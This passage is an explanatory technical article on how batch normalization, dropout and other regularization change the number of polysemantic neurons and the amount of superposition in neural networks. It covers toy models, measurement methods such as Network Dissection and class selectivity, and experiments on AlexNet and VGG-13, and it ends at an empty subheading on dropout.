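# How dropout, normalization and other regularization affect neuron polysemanticity

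## What polysemantic neurons are and how they are counted

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated properties of the input. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) describes one unit of an image classifier that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one property. Networks contain both kinds, in widely varying proportions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in the models studied map cleanly onto one property, and that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

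Polysemantic neurons are mainly a problem for interpretability research, which tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Neurons are an obvious place to start because it is easy to record when a neuron is active and collect the inputs that activate it. These inputs give a usable description of a monosemantic neuron, but a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, so a researcher who knows only that it is active cannot tell which of them is present.

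How engineers train a network may change how many polysemantic neurons it has. Nearly all training uses some form of regularization (a restriction or source of noise that keeps a network from fitting random quirks of its training data) or normalization (a rescaling of activations that makes training faster and more stable). Engineers choose these methods for accuracy and speed, but a method that switches neurons off at random or penalizes every active neuron also changes which arrangements of information across neurons give a low training loss. Researchers have measured the effect of several methods. Studies of dropout, one of the most common, have found opposite effects, partly because they differ on what to count.

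### Neurons, features and directions

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each entry and usually applies a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each coordinate is called a neuron, or unit. A convolutional network applies each set of weights at every position of an image, which produces a map of activations called a channel. In these networks, a neuron means a whole channel.

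A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "dog" or "red", but the term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. They also considered defining it as any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car", or as any property humans can understand, which would exclude those they have not yet noticed.

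*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a simple case of a monosemantic neuron in a language model, one whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing the activation by hand moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Most cases are less clear. As *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out, a unit that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the list of concepts contains "mammal" but polysemantic if it contains only species. Words with several senses add another difficulty in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that detect the form of a particular word. Of these, 67.3 percent were insensitive to the sense in which the text used the word, and only 0.1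 percent were selective for one sense. A metric based on meaning would count a neuron that fires on every "bank", of rivers and of money alike, as polysemantic, although the neuron responds to a single string of letters.

Interpretability researchers mostly assume that a layer represents each feature by adding a vector, called the feature direction, to its activations. The vector is scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A feature direction need not line up with any single neuron. A neuron is monosemantic in the special case where one feature direction runs along its axis in activation space and no other feature direction has a component along that axis.

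### Two neurons, three codes

In a layer with two neurons, activations are points in a plane. If f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of two unrelated features and w₁ and w₂ are their directions, the activation vector is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through several codes, or assignments of features to directions, for such a layer. Three of these codes are enough to distinguish two ideas that people often confuse.

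| Code | Feature directions | Inner product of any two | Polysemantic neurons | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features on the axes | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | none | no |
| The same two, rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | both | no |
| Three features, 120 degrees apart | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | both | yes |

When the feature directions lie on the neuron axes, each neuron carries one feature. After the rotation, feature 1 alone sets both neurons to 0.71, and feature 2 alone sets them to −0.71 and 0.71, so both neurons are polysemantic. The layer loses no information, though. The two directions are still perpendicular, so projecting h onto w₁ returns f₁ exactly, whatever the value of f₂.

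A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so adding a third feature forces some of the directions to overlap. The layer is now in superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has neurons. This overlap causes interference, the error that one feature introduces into the reading of another. Projecting h onto w₁ now gives f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the last two into zeros, so the recovery is perfect. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features.

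So superposition works well as long as features seldom occur together. Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which one neuron stores two features, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. Each feature is present (at strength 1) with probability q, independently of the other. A ReLU decoder errs only when both are present, and then it misses both, so the expected squared error is 2q². Storing only one of the features gives an expected squared error of q. Sharing the neuron is therefore better whenever q is below one half. At q = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. A purely linear decoder gains much less from sharing because it leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

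Polysemanticity and superposition can therefore change separately. Going from the second code in the table to the first removes every polysemantic neuron without changing the number of features, while going from the third to the second removes the superposition but leaves both neurons polysemantic. The only firm link is that if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and every feature affects at least one neuron, then some neuron must respond to two or more features; a polysemantic neuron does not imply that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, identify the same two ways a neuron can become polysemantic, through rotated or overlapping directions, and study only the overlapping kind. Because the two properties can change separately, Shi and colleagues leave neurons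 out of their definition of superposition, requiring instead that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder recovers every feature to within a stated tolerance.

### A toy model that does not change when it is rotated

Much of the theory rests on a small network that Elhage and colleagues built in order to watch superposition form. Its input x has n entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into m neurons, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

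h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and Wᵀ maps the hidden layer h back to the features. Training minimizes the squared differences between x and x′, each weighted by its feature's importance. The model is called the "ReLU-output model" because it applies a nonlinearity only at the output.

With five features and two neurons, the result depends on the sparsity. When features are always present, the network gives the two most important ones a perpendicular direction each and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. The loss shows why. For inputs in which a single feature is present at full strength, it comes to

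Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ its direction. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the interference, and the ReLU makes it free wherever two directions have a negative inner product, as the opposite pairs and the triangle of the previous example do. The sparser the data, the larger the share of non-blank inputs that contain just one feature, and the more this expression dominates the total loss.

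Now rotate the hidden layer by replacing W with OW, where O is an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection. The output depends on W only through the product WᵀW, and

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

because OᵀO is the identity. The rotated network gives the same output for every input and has the same loss. It may have entirely different neurons. The first two codes in the table are one and the same solution as far as this loss is concerned, so the number of polysemantic neurons in a trained copy of the model is arbitrary, while the amount of superposition is a definite quantity.

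Asking about neurons only makes sense in a layer with a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues created one by adding a second ReLU, so that h = ReLU(Wx). In the rotated code, feature 2 alone used to give −0.71 and 0.71. The new ReLU changes the first number to zero, so features 1 and 2 both read as 0.5, and the rotation, which caused no error before, now causes one.

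Elhage and colleagues trained the network with ten features and five neurons, keeping the best of 1,000 runs at each setting. Every neuron was monosemantic when features were present at least about half the time. When features were present 5 to 8 percent of the time, the network represented eight of them with its five neurons, all of which were polysemantic. At frequencies in between, it had both kinds of neuron. A privileged basis therefore allows features to align with neurons but does not guarantee it. They acknowledge as a weakness of the second model that its hidden ReLU is not useful. If the hidden layer has a bias, training shifts all the neurons into the positive range, where a ReLU has no effect.

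### The training methods

Dropout sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training. In the form that most software uses, it replaces the activation hᵢ of neuron i with

h̃ᵢ = mᵢhᵢ / (1 − p)

where p is the dropout rate and mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, drawn afresh at each training step. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average activation the same, and after training all neurons stay on. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, introduced the method to stop neurons from co-adapting, by which they meant coming to depend too closely on the presence of particular other neurons.

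Batch normalization subtracts each neuron's mean over the current batch of training examples, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Layer normalization does the same, but computes the mean and standard deviation across all the neurons in a layer for one example at a time. An L1 penalty adds a term to the loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the activations or weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which in plain gradient descent is equivalent to penalizing the sum of squared weights. Adversarial training replaces some or all training inputs with slightly altered versions chosen to make the network make mistakes.

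Some of these methods create a privileged basis by themselves. Dropout does this because it deletes individual coordinates, which singles out the axes from all other directions. An L1 penalty on activations also does this, because a feature of strength 1 has a penalty of 1 when it lies on an axis and 1.41 when it lies at 45 degrees between two axes. Weight decay on W does not create a privileged basis, since a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

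### Measures of single neurons

Network Dissection is the measure behind much of the evidence from image classifiers. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, begin with Broden, a collection of images in which people or software have marked 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes, most of them down to the pixel. They run every image through the network and record the activation map of each unit. For each unit they then find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of its activations exceed, over all images and positions. The regions above the threshold form the unit's mask, M, which they enlarge to the size of the image and compare with the marked region L of each concept by intersection over union:

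IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

with both areas summed over the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and it receives the label of that one best concept. The number of different concepts that appear among the labels of a layer is its count of unique detectors. Dividing by the union has a purpose, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates with a unit that fires only on pets. A score based on the share of the unit's activity that falls inside a concept would be perfect for "pet" and equally perfect for "animal". IoU is perfect for "pet" alone.

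The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit's mask and a concept cover equal areas, an overlap of about 8 percent is enough to pass, and the other 92 percent of the unit's strongest activity can lie outside the concept. La Rosa and colleagues found that in the last layer of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the label from Network Dissection covers on average 14 percent of the activity used in the analysis. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the method to allow logical formulas as labels, such as "water or river, and not blue", and then inspected 128 randomly chosen units of a similar network by hand. They judged that 31 percent fired for at least some unrelated concepts, even within the top 0.5 percent of activations. The mean IoU with a single label in their network was 0.059, above the cutoff, so many of those polysemantic units would probably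 have been counted as detectors of a single concept.

The labels can also mislead in the other direction. Network Dissection labeled one of Mu and Andreas's units "bullring", but it responded to most kinds of sports fields. Another unit responded to vertical rails, a coherent property, but the best available formula was "cradle or bus or fire escape". Such units score badly because Broden has no label for what they detect. Zhou and colleagues had people check the labels. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by humans. They accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels for the first layer.

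La Rosa and colleagues looked below the top 0.5 percent, dividing each unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and labelling each range. By their own judgment, which they call subjective, about 85 percent of 128 units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the full span. Some of the increase from 31 to 85 percent may come from the method. In the same classifier, 93 percent of units had a weakest range with the sort of label that the procedure also assigns to an untrained network, such as "black or blue or grey". The safer conclusion is that a count of polysemantic units depends heavily on how much of the activation range it covers, and that counts made at different cutoffs are not comparable.

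The number of unique detectors is a property of the whole layer, so twenty units that all detect dogs add only one to the count. This matters for regularization because a training method that made a network keep several copies of each feature, so that no single neuron was indispensable, would lower the count even if every neuron remained perfectly monosemantic. The total number of units that pass the cutoff helps distinguish this redundancy from a loss of monosemanticity, and Zhou and colleagues report it for some of their comparisons. Unlike the toy model's loss, the count of unique detectors depends on the choice of axes. A random rotation of one AlexNet layer removed 80 percent of its unique detectors.

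Class selectivity needs no marked concepts, only the class labels that come with the training task. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over the test images of each class and compute

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for the unit's preferred class and μ_rest the average over all the others. The index is 0 for a unit equally active for every class and 1 for a unit active for one class only.

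Class selectivity has obvious gaps as a measure of polysemanticity. A unit that detects only wheels is active for cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity is middling even though it is monosemantic. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine selectivity for features, and that a unit with a little information about every class scores low. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which captures information about many classes.

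The selectivity index can also miss polysemantic units that respond to only a few classes, especially when the dataset has many classes. Suppose a unit responds equally to two unrelated classes and to no others. With ten classes, μ_rest is one ninth of μ_max and the index is 0.8. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard dataset for training image classifiers, the index is 0.998, almost the same as for a perfect single-class detector. Low selectivity is therefore evidence that a unit responds to many classes, but high selectivity does little to show whether it responds to one class or a few.

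Newer scores do not use labels. *DUNE* (2026) adapts two measures from earlier work. It takes the 30 images that activate a unit most and uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to turn each into a vector. The unit's clarity is the average similarity among the vectors. Its polysemanticity score is the distance between the cluster centers when the vectors are split into two clusters. These measures are not limited to a fixed vocabulary, but they depend on which images CLIP represents as similar, and they ignore weaker activations. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists several other recent scores and proposes one that requires neither labels nor an outside model. The best-known experiments on batch normalization and dropout in image classifiers predate all of these scores and use Network Dissection or class selectivity.

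### Measures of how many features a layer holds

Superposition calls for a different kind of count. In the toy model, the squared length of a feature's direction is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not. Adding up the squared lengths, which gives the squared Frobenius norm of W, therefore roughly counts the features represented, and Elhage and colleagues define

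dimensions per feature = m / ‖W‖²

with m the number of hidden neurons. The two-feature codes in the table both give 2/2 = 1. The three-feature code gives 2/3, and lower values mean more superposition. That the first two codes come out equal is no accident, because the Frobenius norm is the same after any rotation. The measure carries no information about whether neurons are polysemantic.

A version for individual features is the squared length of a feature's direction divided by the sum of the squared projections of all feature directions, including its own, onto that direction. Scherlis and colleagues call this the feature's capacity, meaning the fraction of a dimension that the feature gets. It is also 2/3 for each of the three features in the plane.

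Computing either quantity requires the matrix that maps known features to neurons, which nobody has outside toy models. The layer-wide ratio, unlike capacity, also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling all the weights divides the ratio by four, although the overlaps between directions stay the same. Any method that changes the size of the weights could therefore change the ratio without changing how features share neurons.

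Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, devised an estimate for networks whose features are unknown. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations. This is a second, small network that rebuilds the activations from a larger set of units, called latents, under an L1 penalty that keeps most latents at zero on any one input. Ideally each latent then stands for one feature. Next they compute the share pᵢ of the total latent activation that belongs to latent i, and from the shares the number of effective features:

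F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F, the effective number of features, is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. If 100 latents have equal shares, F is 100. If one latent takes 90 percent and the other 99 split the rest evenly, F is about 2.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives effective features per neuron, and Bereska and colleagues call it superposition when this ratio exceeds 1.

They validated the measure on 100 toy models with 20 features, 5 neurons and sparsities from nearly 0 to nearly 1. For each model, they computed reference values directly from the weights and compared them with values from a sparse autoencoder with 40 latents, trained only on the model's activations. The correlation was 0.94 ± 0.02. This is a good result, but the toy data fit the method's assumptions that features are independent and that each has its own direction. It is weaker evidence that the measure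 works on trained classifiers, where nobody can compute reference values.

The estimate also depends on the autoencoder's settings. On a small task that combines several parity puzzles, Bereska and colleagues varied the number of latents from half the layer's width to sixteen times its width. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as latents were added. At 0.01 it kept rising as the autoencoder split single features into finer pieces, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. They advise comparing networks only under identical settings and not treating F as a literal count of features.

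Identical settings may not be enough to compare networks trained with different regularization. Halving every activation in a layer divides the squared reconstruction error by four but only halves the L1 penalty, so the same coefficient gives the penalty more weight relative to the error when activations are smaller. Normalization and penalties routinely change the scale of activations. Unless the experimenter first brings the activations to a common scale, a drop in F could partly be due to this change.

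Rotating a layer does not, in principle, change F or the toy-model ratio. F stays the same because an autoencoder whose weights are rotated along with the layer produces the same latents. A network can therefore have fewer effective features and more polysemantic neurons at once. Bereska and colleagues report that dropout lowers the number of effective features, which is compatible with dropout making individual neurons harder to interpret.

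## Batch normalization in image classifiers

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training. With batch normalization and a few adjusted settings, an ImageNet classifier matched the original model's accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps, and the method soon became standard in image classifiers. In 2017, researchers counting interpretable units found far fewer in a network trained with batch normalization than in one trained without it.

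### What the method does to one channel

Take one channel of a convolutional layer. For a batch of m images, each giving a map of p × q numbers, the channel produces m·p·q values. Batch normalization computes their mean μ and variance σ² and replaces each value x with y, in two steps:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns for each channel. Ioffe and Szegedy put this operation between the convolution and the nonlinearity, so in a network with ReLUs the channel's output is ReLU(y).

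Suppose the channel's values have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Normalization turns a value of 7 into 2 and a value of 3 into 0. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the ReLU then sets every value below the channel's average to zero, which is half of the values if their distribution is symmetric. Lowering β to −1 means that only values more than one standard deviation above the average stay above zero, about 16 percent of them if the distribution is a bell curve. The learned scale and shift therefore control how often the channel is active, regardless of how large or small its weights are. They can also undo the normalization if γ equals the standard deviation and β equals the mean.

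After training, fixed averages replace μ and σ², so batch normalization becomes y = ax + b, with the same a and b for every image. Both constants can be folded into the weights and bias of the convolution. An ordinary network could therefore compute the same function as a trained network with batch normalization, and any difference in their units arises during training.

Batch normalization changes training considerably. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten doesn't change its normalized output but divides the gradient for those weights by ten, which keeps large weights from growing out of control and makes high learning rates possible. Ioffe and Szegedy trained one network at 30 times the original learning rate, while the unnormalized version diverged at five times the original rate. The method also adds noise, since an image's activations depend on which other images are in its batch. They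 found that this noise regularized the network enough that they could weaken or remove dropout.

### Fewer interpretable units in AlexNet

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested how several training conditions affect the number of unique detectors. Their baseline was an AlexNet that classified photographs from Places205, which has 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories such as kitchens and coasts. One variant had the same architecture with batch normalization added at every convolutional layer.

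The batch-normalized variant was slightly more accurate than the baseline, at 50.5 percent against about 50.0 percent, but it had far fewer interpretable units. Bau and colleagues plot the counts in a bar chart without printing them, and write only that interpretability seems to decrease significantly. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the drop, because three more copies of the baseline, each from a different random start, ended with similar numbers of detectors. The choice of cutoff is also unlikely to explain it, because other IoU thresholds changed how many units counted as detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. The main weakness is that they describe only one network with batch normalization, in one architecture and on one task.

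The count of unique detectors could be lower because units have become polysemantic, because several units have come to detect the same concept, or because units respond to things that Broden has no label for. Bau and colleagues proposed a version of the first explanation, in which training rotates the layer's features away from the neuron axes. As in the two-neuron example, such a rotation would make neurons polysemantic without creating superposition.

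### Rotating a layer on purpose

The proposal rests on the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a random rotation removed 80 percent of a layer's unique detectors. Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 activations of conv5, the last convolutional layer of the Places205 network, by a random orthogonal matrix. Each new "unit" was a random mixture of all the old ones, and they scored these mixtures as if they were ordinary units. They also tried partial rotations, and the number of unique detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew. The result contradicts an earlier report that single units were no more interpretable than random combinations of units, and it shows that training had aligned many concepts with individual neurons.

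Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a dataset of 365 scene categories. Both networks lost a large share of their detectors. The Places365 network lost more, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to it having more detectors before rotation.

The rotation need not reduce accuracy, because the next layer can undo it by first multiplying by Qᵀ. Zhou and colleagues also checked that ordinary training works with rotated features. They froze the Places365 network up to the pooling step after conv5, reset the three fully connected layers above it and retrained them. The original network's accuracy was 50.3 percent. Retraining raised it to 51.9 percent with the normal features and 51.7 percent with randomly rotated ones.

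The layers above conv5, then, work almost equally well with any set of axes. This is expected, because a fully connected layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, which can absorb a rotation. The ReLU and the pooling step, which treat each channel separately, both came before the rotation. Rotating before the ReLU would have changed what the network computes, as in the toy model with a second ReLU. Concepts therefore probably line up with neurons because of these channel-by-channel operations, which a network with batch normalization still has.

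### Does batch normalization whiten activations?

Bau and colleagues offered an intuition for why the detectors were lost. They suggested that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training, with a similar effect to the random rotation.

Whitening a layer transforms its activations so that every channel has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two channels are correlated. The covariance matrix of the whitened activations is the identity matrix I. After a rotation Q, it becomes QIQᵀ, which is still I, so means and covariances give no reason to prefer one set of axes to another. If batch normalization whitened activations, the explanation would be somewhat convincing.

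Standard batch normalization normalizes each channel separately, which is only part of whitening. Ioffe and Szegedy decided against full whitening because it requires the inverse square root of the whole covariance matrix, and a batch is often too small to estimate that matrix. Two channels with a correlation of 0.8 therefore still have a correlation of 0.8 after batch normalization. Rotating the normalized pair by 45 degrees gives axes with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and a second round of batch normalization would shrink the first and stretch the second. Batch normalization therefore singles out the neuron axes and, by the definition given earlier, contributes to a privileged basis, although the learned scales can offset the stretching.

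Fully whitened layers can also have interpretable units. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replace batch normalization with a module that, unlike batch normalization, decorrelates the channels. The module also aligns the layer's axes with chosen concepts. This is possible because whitened activations stay white under any rotation, so a designer can choose a rotation that makes the units interpretable. They report that the module can be used in any layer without hurting accuracy.

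The normalizing step by itself has practically no effect on a unit's Network Dissection score, which depends only on where the unit's strongest 0.5 percent of activations fall. Multiplying all activations by a positive number, or adding a constant, changes the threshold in the same way and so selects the same regions. A ReLU afterwards makes little difference as long as the unit is active at more than 0.5 percent of positions. A negative learned scale γ would make the unit fire most strongly where it had been weakest, but training would have to produce that negative value. The detectors in AlexNet therefore disappeared because training led to different weights.

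Several features of training could be responsible, including the noise from the batch, the altered step sizes and the control over how often each channel is active. The AlexNet comparison cannot separate their effects. A weaker version of the whitening explanation may still hold, in which evening out the scales of channels makes it easier for training to drift between sets of axes, but Bau and colleagues did not measure this drift.

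### Lower class selectivity

A second line of evidence uses class labels instead of labeled concepts. Morcos and colleagues trained an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with and without batch normalization, and compared four networks of each kind. A large fraction of channels had high class selectivity in the networks without batch normalization. Selectivity was substantially lower in the networks that used it, and the mutual information between a channel's activation and the class was higher. They concluded that batch normalization makes channels less likely to concentrate on one class and more likely to carry some information about many.

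This agrees with the AlexNet result, but class selectivity has a weakness that the Network Dissection score does not: adding a constant to a unit's activations changes it. If a unit averages 2 for its preferred class and 0.2 for the others, its selectivity is 1.8/2.2, or 0.82. Adding 1 to every activation raises the averages to 3 and 1.2 and lowers the selectivity to 1.8/4.2, or 0.43, although the unit distinguishes the classes exactly as well as before. Batch normalization adds a learned shift to every channel. If batch normalization makes channels active on more images, their selectivity will tend to fall for this reason alone. Their mutual information may also rise, because a channel that outputs zero for most images does not distinguish between those images.

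Morcos and colleagues note in a footnote that the networks without batch normalization had some dead channels, which never activate and have a selectivity of 0. These channels also carry no information about the class. They therefore make the selectivity gap between the two kinds of network look smaller than it is among working channels, and the gap in mutual information look larger.

Morcos and colleagues also switched off channels one after another, in random order, and tracked accuracy. The networks with batch normalization were consistently and substantially more robust. This is evidence that they spread information over more channels, but it does not show whether those channels are polysemantic. A network would survive the loss of a few channels if several monosemantic channels detected each feature, or if every channel mixed many features.

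In a follow-up, *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the loss that directly raises or lowers class selectivity. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on test accuracy, and nearly to zero with a drop in accuracy of about 2 percent. In a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity increased accuracy by more than 2 percent. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every model they tried. Many solutions with very different selectivity thus perform about equally well, so a method like batch normalization could influence which of them training reaches.

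### Damage to single classes

Morcos and colleagues found that removing a highly selective unit usually does little harm to overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the effect of removing a unit. They set a unit's weights and bias to zero, remeasured accuracy on each class and recorded the largest drop for any class, which they call the unit's max class accuracy drop.

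One conv5 unit in the AlexNet trained on Places365 responds to beds. Removing it lowers overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels falls by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15 percent. The overall drop is an average over 365 classes, so 0.2 points overall is a total of roughly 73 points, and those two classes account for about half of it. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowers accuracy on some class by more than 10 percent, and the largest drop is 50 percent. Removing units with higher class selectivity tends to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class.

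When Zhou, Sun and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers, overall accuracy stayed about the same, but removing a single unit caused less damage to the class it affected most. This was true in every layer. (Applying dropout to conv5 reduced the damage much more in that layer.) The researchers interpreted this as a sign that each unit carried less class-specific information. Redundancy would also reduce the damage, because removing one of two bed detectors has little effect on accuracy for bedrooms.

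The same experiments give a reason to doubt that batch normalization acts like a random rotation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared removing single units with removing random directions in AlexNet and in a ResNet-18, which uses batch normalization throughout. In both networks, removing a unit damaged the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. If batch normalization had completely scrambled the axes, the ResNet-18's units would have been no more specialized than random directions.

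The accuracy a class loses when a unit is removed is also an imperfect guide to whether that unit is interpretable. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. When they removed the 20 units, out of 512, that were most important for the class "ski resort", accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 53.5 percent, where guessing gives 50, while accuracy over all classes barely changed. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across the layer, units important to many classes matched labeled concepts better than units important to only one class or none. A tree detector, for example, can help identify forests, parks and ski resorts. Smaller damage per class could therefore accompany either better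 or worse concept detectors.

### Architectures that use batch normalization

A comparison of five architectures suggests that batch normalization does not always make units hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found the most unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of ResNet, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. ResNet and DenseNet both rely on batch normalization, while the original VGG and AlexNet do not use it.

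These architectures differ in many other ways, including depth and width. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-152, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues widened conv5 of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and replaced its fully connected layers with averaging. The layer gained many more unique detectors, while accuracy stayed within about half a point of the original. Morcos and colleagues objected to comparing absolute counts for the same reason, and added that selectivity increases with depth.

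Dividing the number of distinct concepts by the number of units puts VGG first, but it does not solve the problem. The ratio is biased against wide layers because two units that detect the same concept count only once. In the widening experiment, going beyond 768 units to 1,024 or 2,048 added no significant number of new concepts, so the ratio would have fallen even if every added unit had been monosemantic. The architecture comparison shows that a network with batch normalization can have many concept detectors, but not whether the same network would have had more without it.

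### A comparison in VGG-13

The supplementary tables of *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) provide a cleaner test. The study trained VGG-13 networks with and without batch normalization on a small subset of ImageNet. Its purpose was to examine other training choices, and it does not discuss the difference between the two. For each neuron in the penultimate layer, it took the 50 images that activated the neuron most and compared them using DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. It reports clarity and polysemanticity scores of the kind described earlier, along with redundancy, which is the average similarity between each neuron's images and those of its closest match in the layer. In user studies, the clarity and polysemanticity scores correlated with human judgments at 0.74 or better.

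Each cell gives the score in percent without batch normalization, then with it.

| Training | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (100 epochs, 26 classes) | 41.8 / 35.5 | 83.3 / 84.7 | 81.6 / 79.1 |
| 400 epochs | 42.7 / 33.8 | 82.9 / 85.0 | 81.3 / 76.7 |
| Stronger image augmentation | 42.1 / 35.2 | 83.7 / 85.0 | 81.6 / 78.9 |
| No image augmentation | 34.3 / 35.6 | 84.6 / 84.2 | 79.3 / 80.8 |
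| Two classes instead of 26 | 35.1 / 33.5 | 85.3 / 82.7 | 82.2 / 83.8 |
| With dropout | 47.1 / 39.6 | 83.7 / 78.4 | 85.1 / 81.6 |
| With an L1 penalty on activations | 52.1 / 48.0 | 83.2 / 71.8 | 52.9 / 82.8 |

Under the default settings, the network with batch normalization had lower clarity than the one without, in line with the AlexNet result. The gap was about six points, while each network's clarity varied by no more than a point across tables that repeat the default settings. Longer training did not close the gap. Both networks had the same initial learning rate and schedule, so a higher nominal learning rate cannot be the cause, though batch normalization changes how far a given learning rate moves the weights. Redundancy was slightly lower with batch normalization, which is evidence against the idea that it reduces the variety of detectors by duplicating them, at least in this network.

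The gap in clarity disappears, however, when training leaves out image augmentation, the random crops and flips that vary the training images. The network without batch normalization then loses more than seven points of clarity, while the network with it hardly changes. The polysemanticity scores are even less consistent. With batch normalization, they are slightly higher in three of the seven rows and lower in the other four, by as much as 11 points when training includes an L1 penalty. Lower clarity doesn't always come with higher polysemanticity, because a neuron whose top images vary widely without falling into two distinct groups scores low on both. In these networks, batch normalization usually made it harder to see what a neuron's top images had in common, but its effect on polysemanticity depended on the rest of the training setup.

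## Dropout in image classifiers

AlexNet has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8), and it normally uses dropout only in fc6 and fc7. Researchers found that removing dropout left conv5 with fewer object detectors. Extending dropout to conv5 left that layer with far fewer interpretable units of any kind. Dropout therefore seems to help in the first experiment and harm in the second, and the main difference between them is which layer loses neurons during training.

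### Dropout above the measured layer

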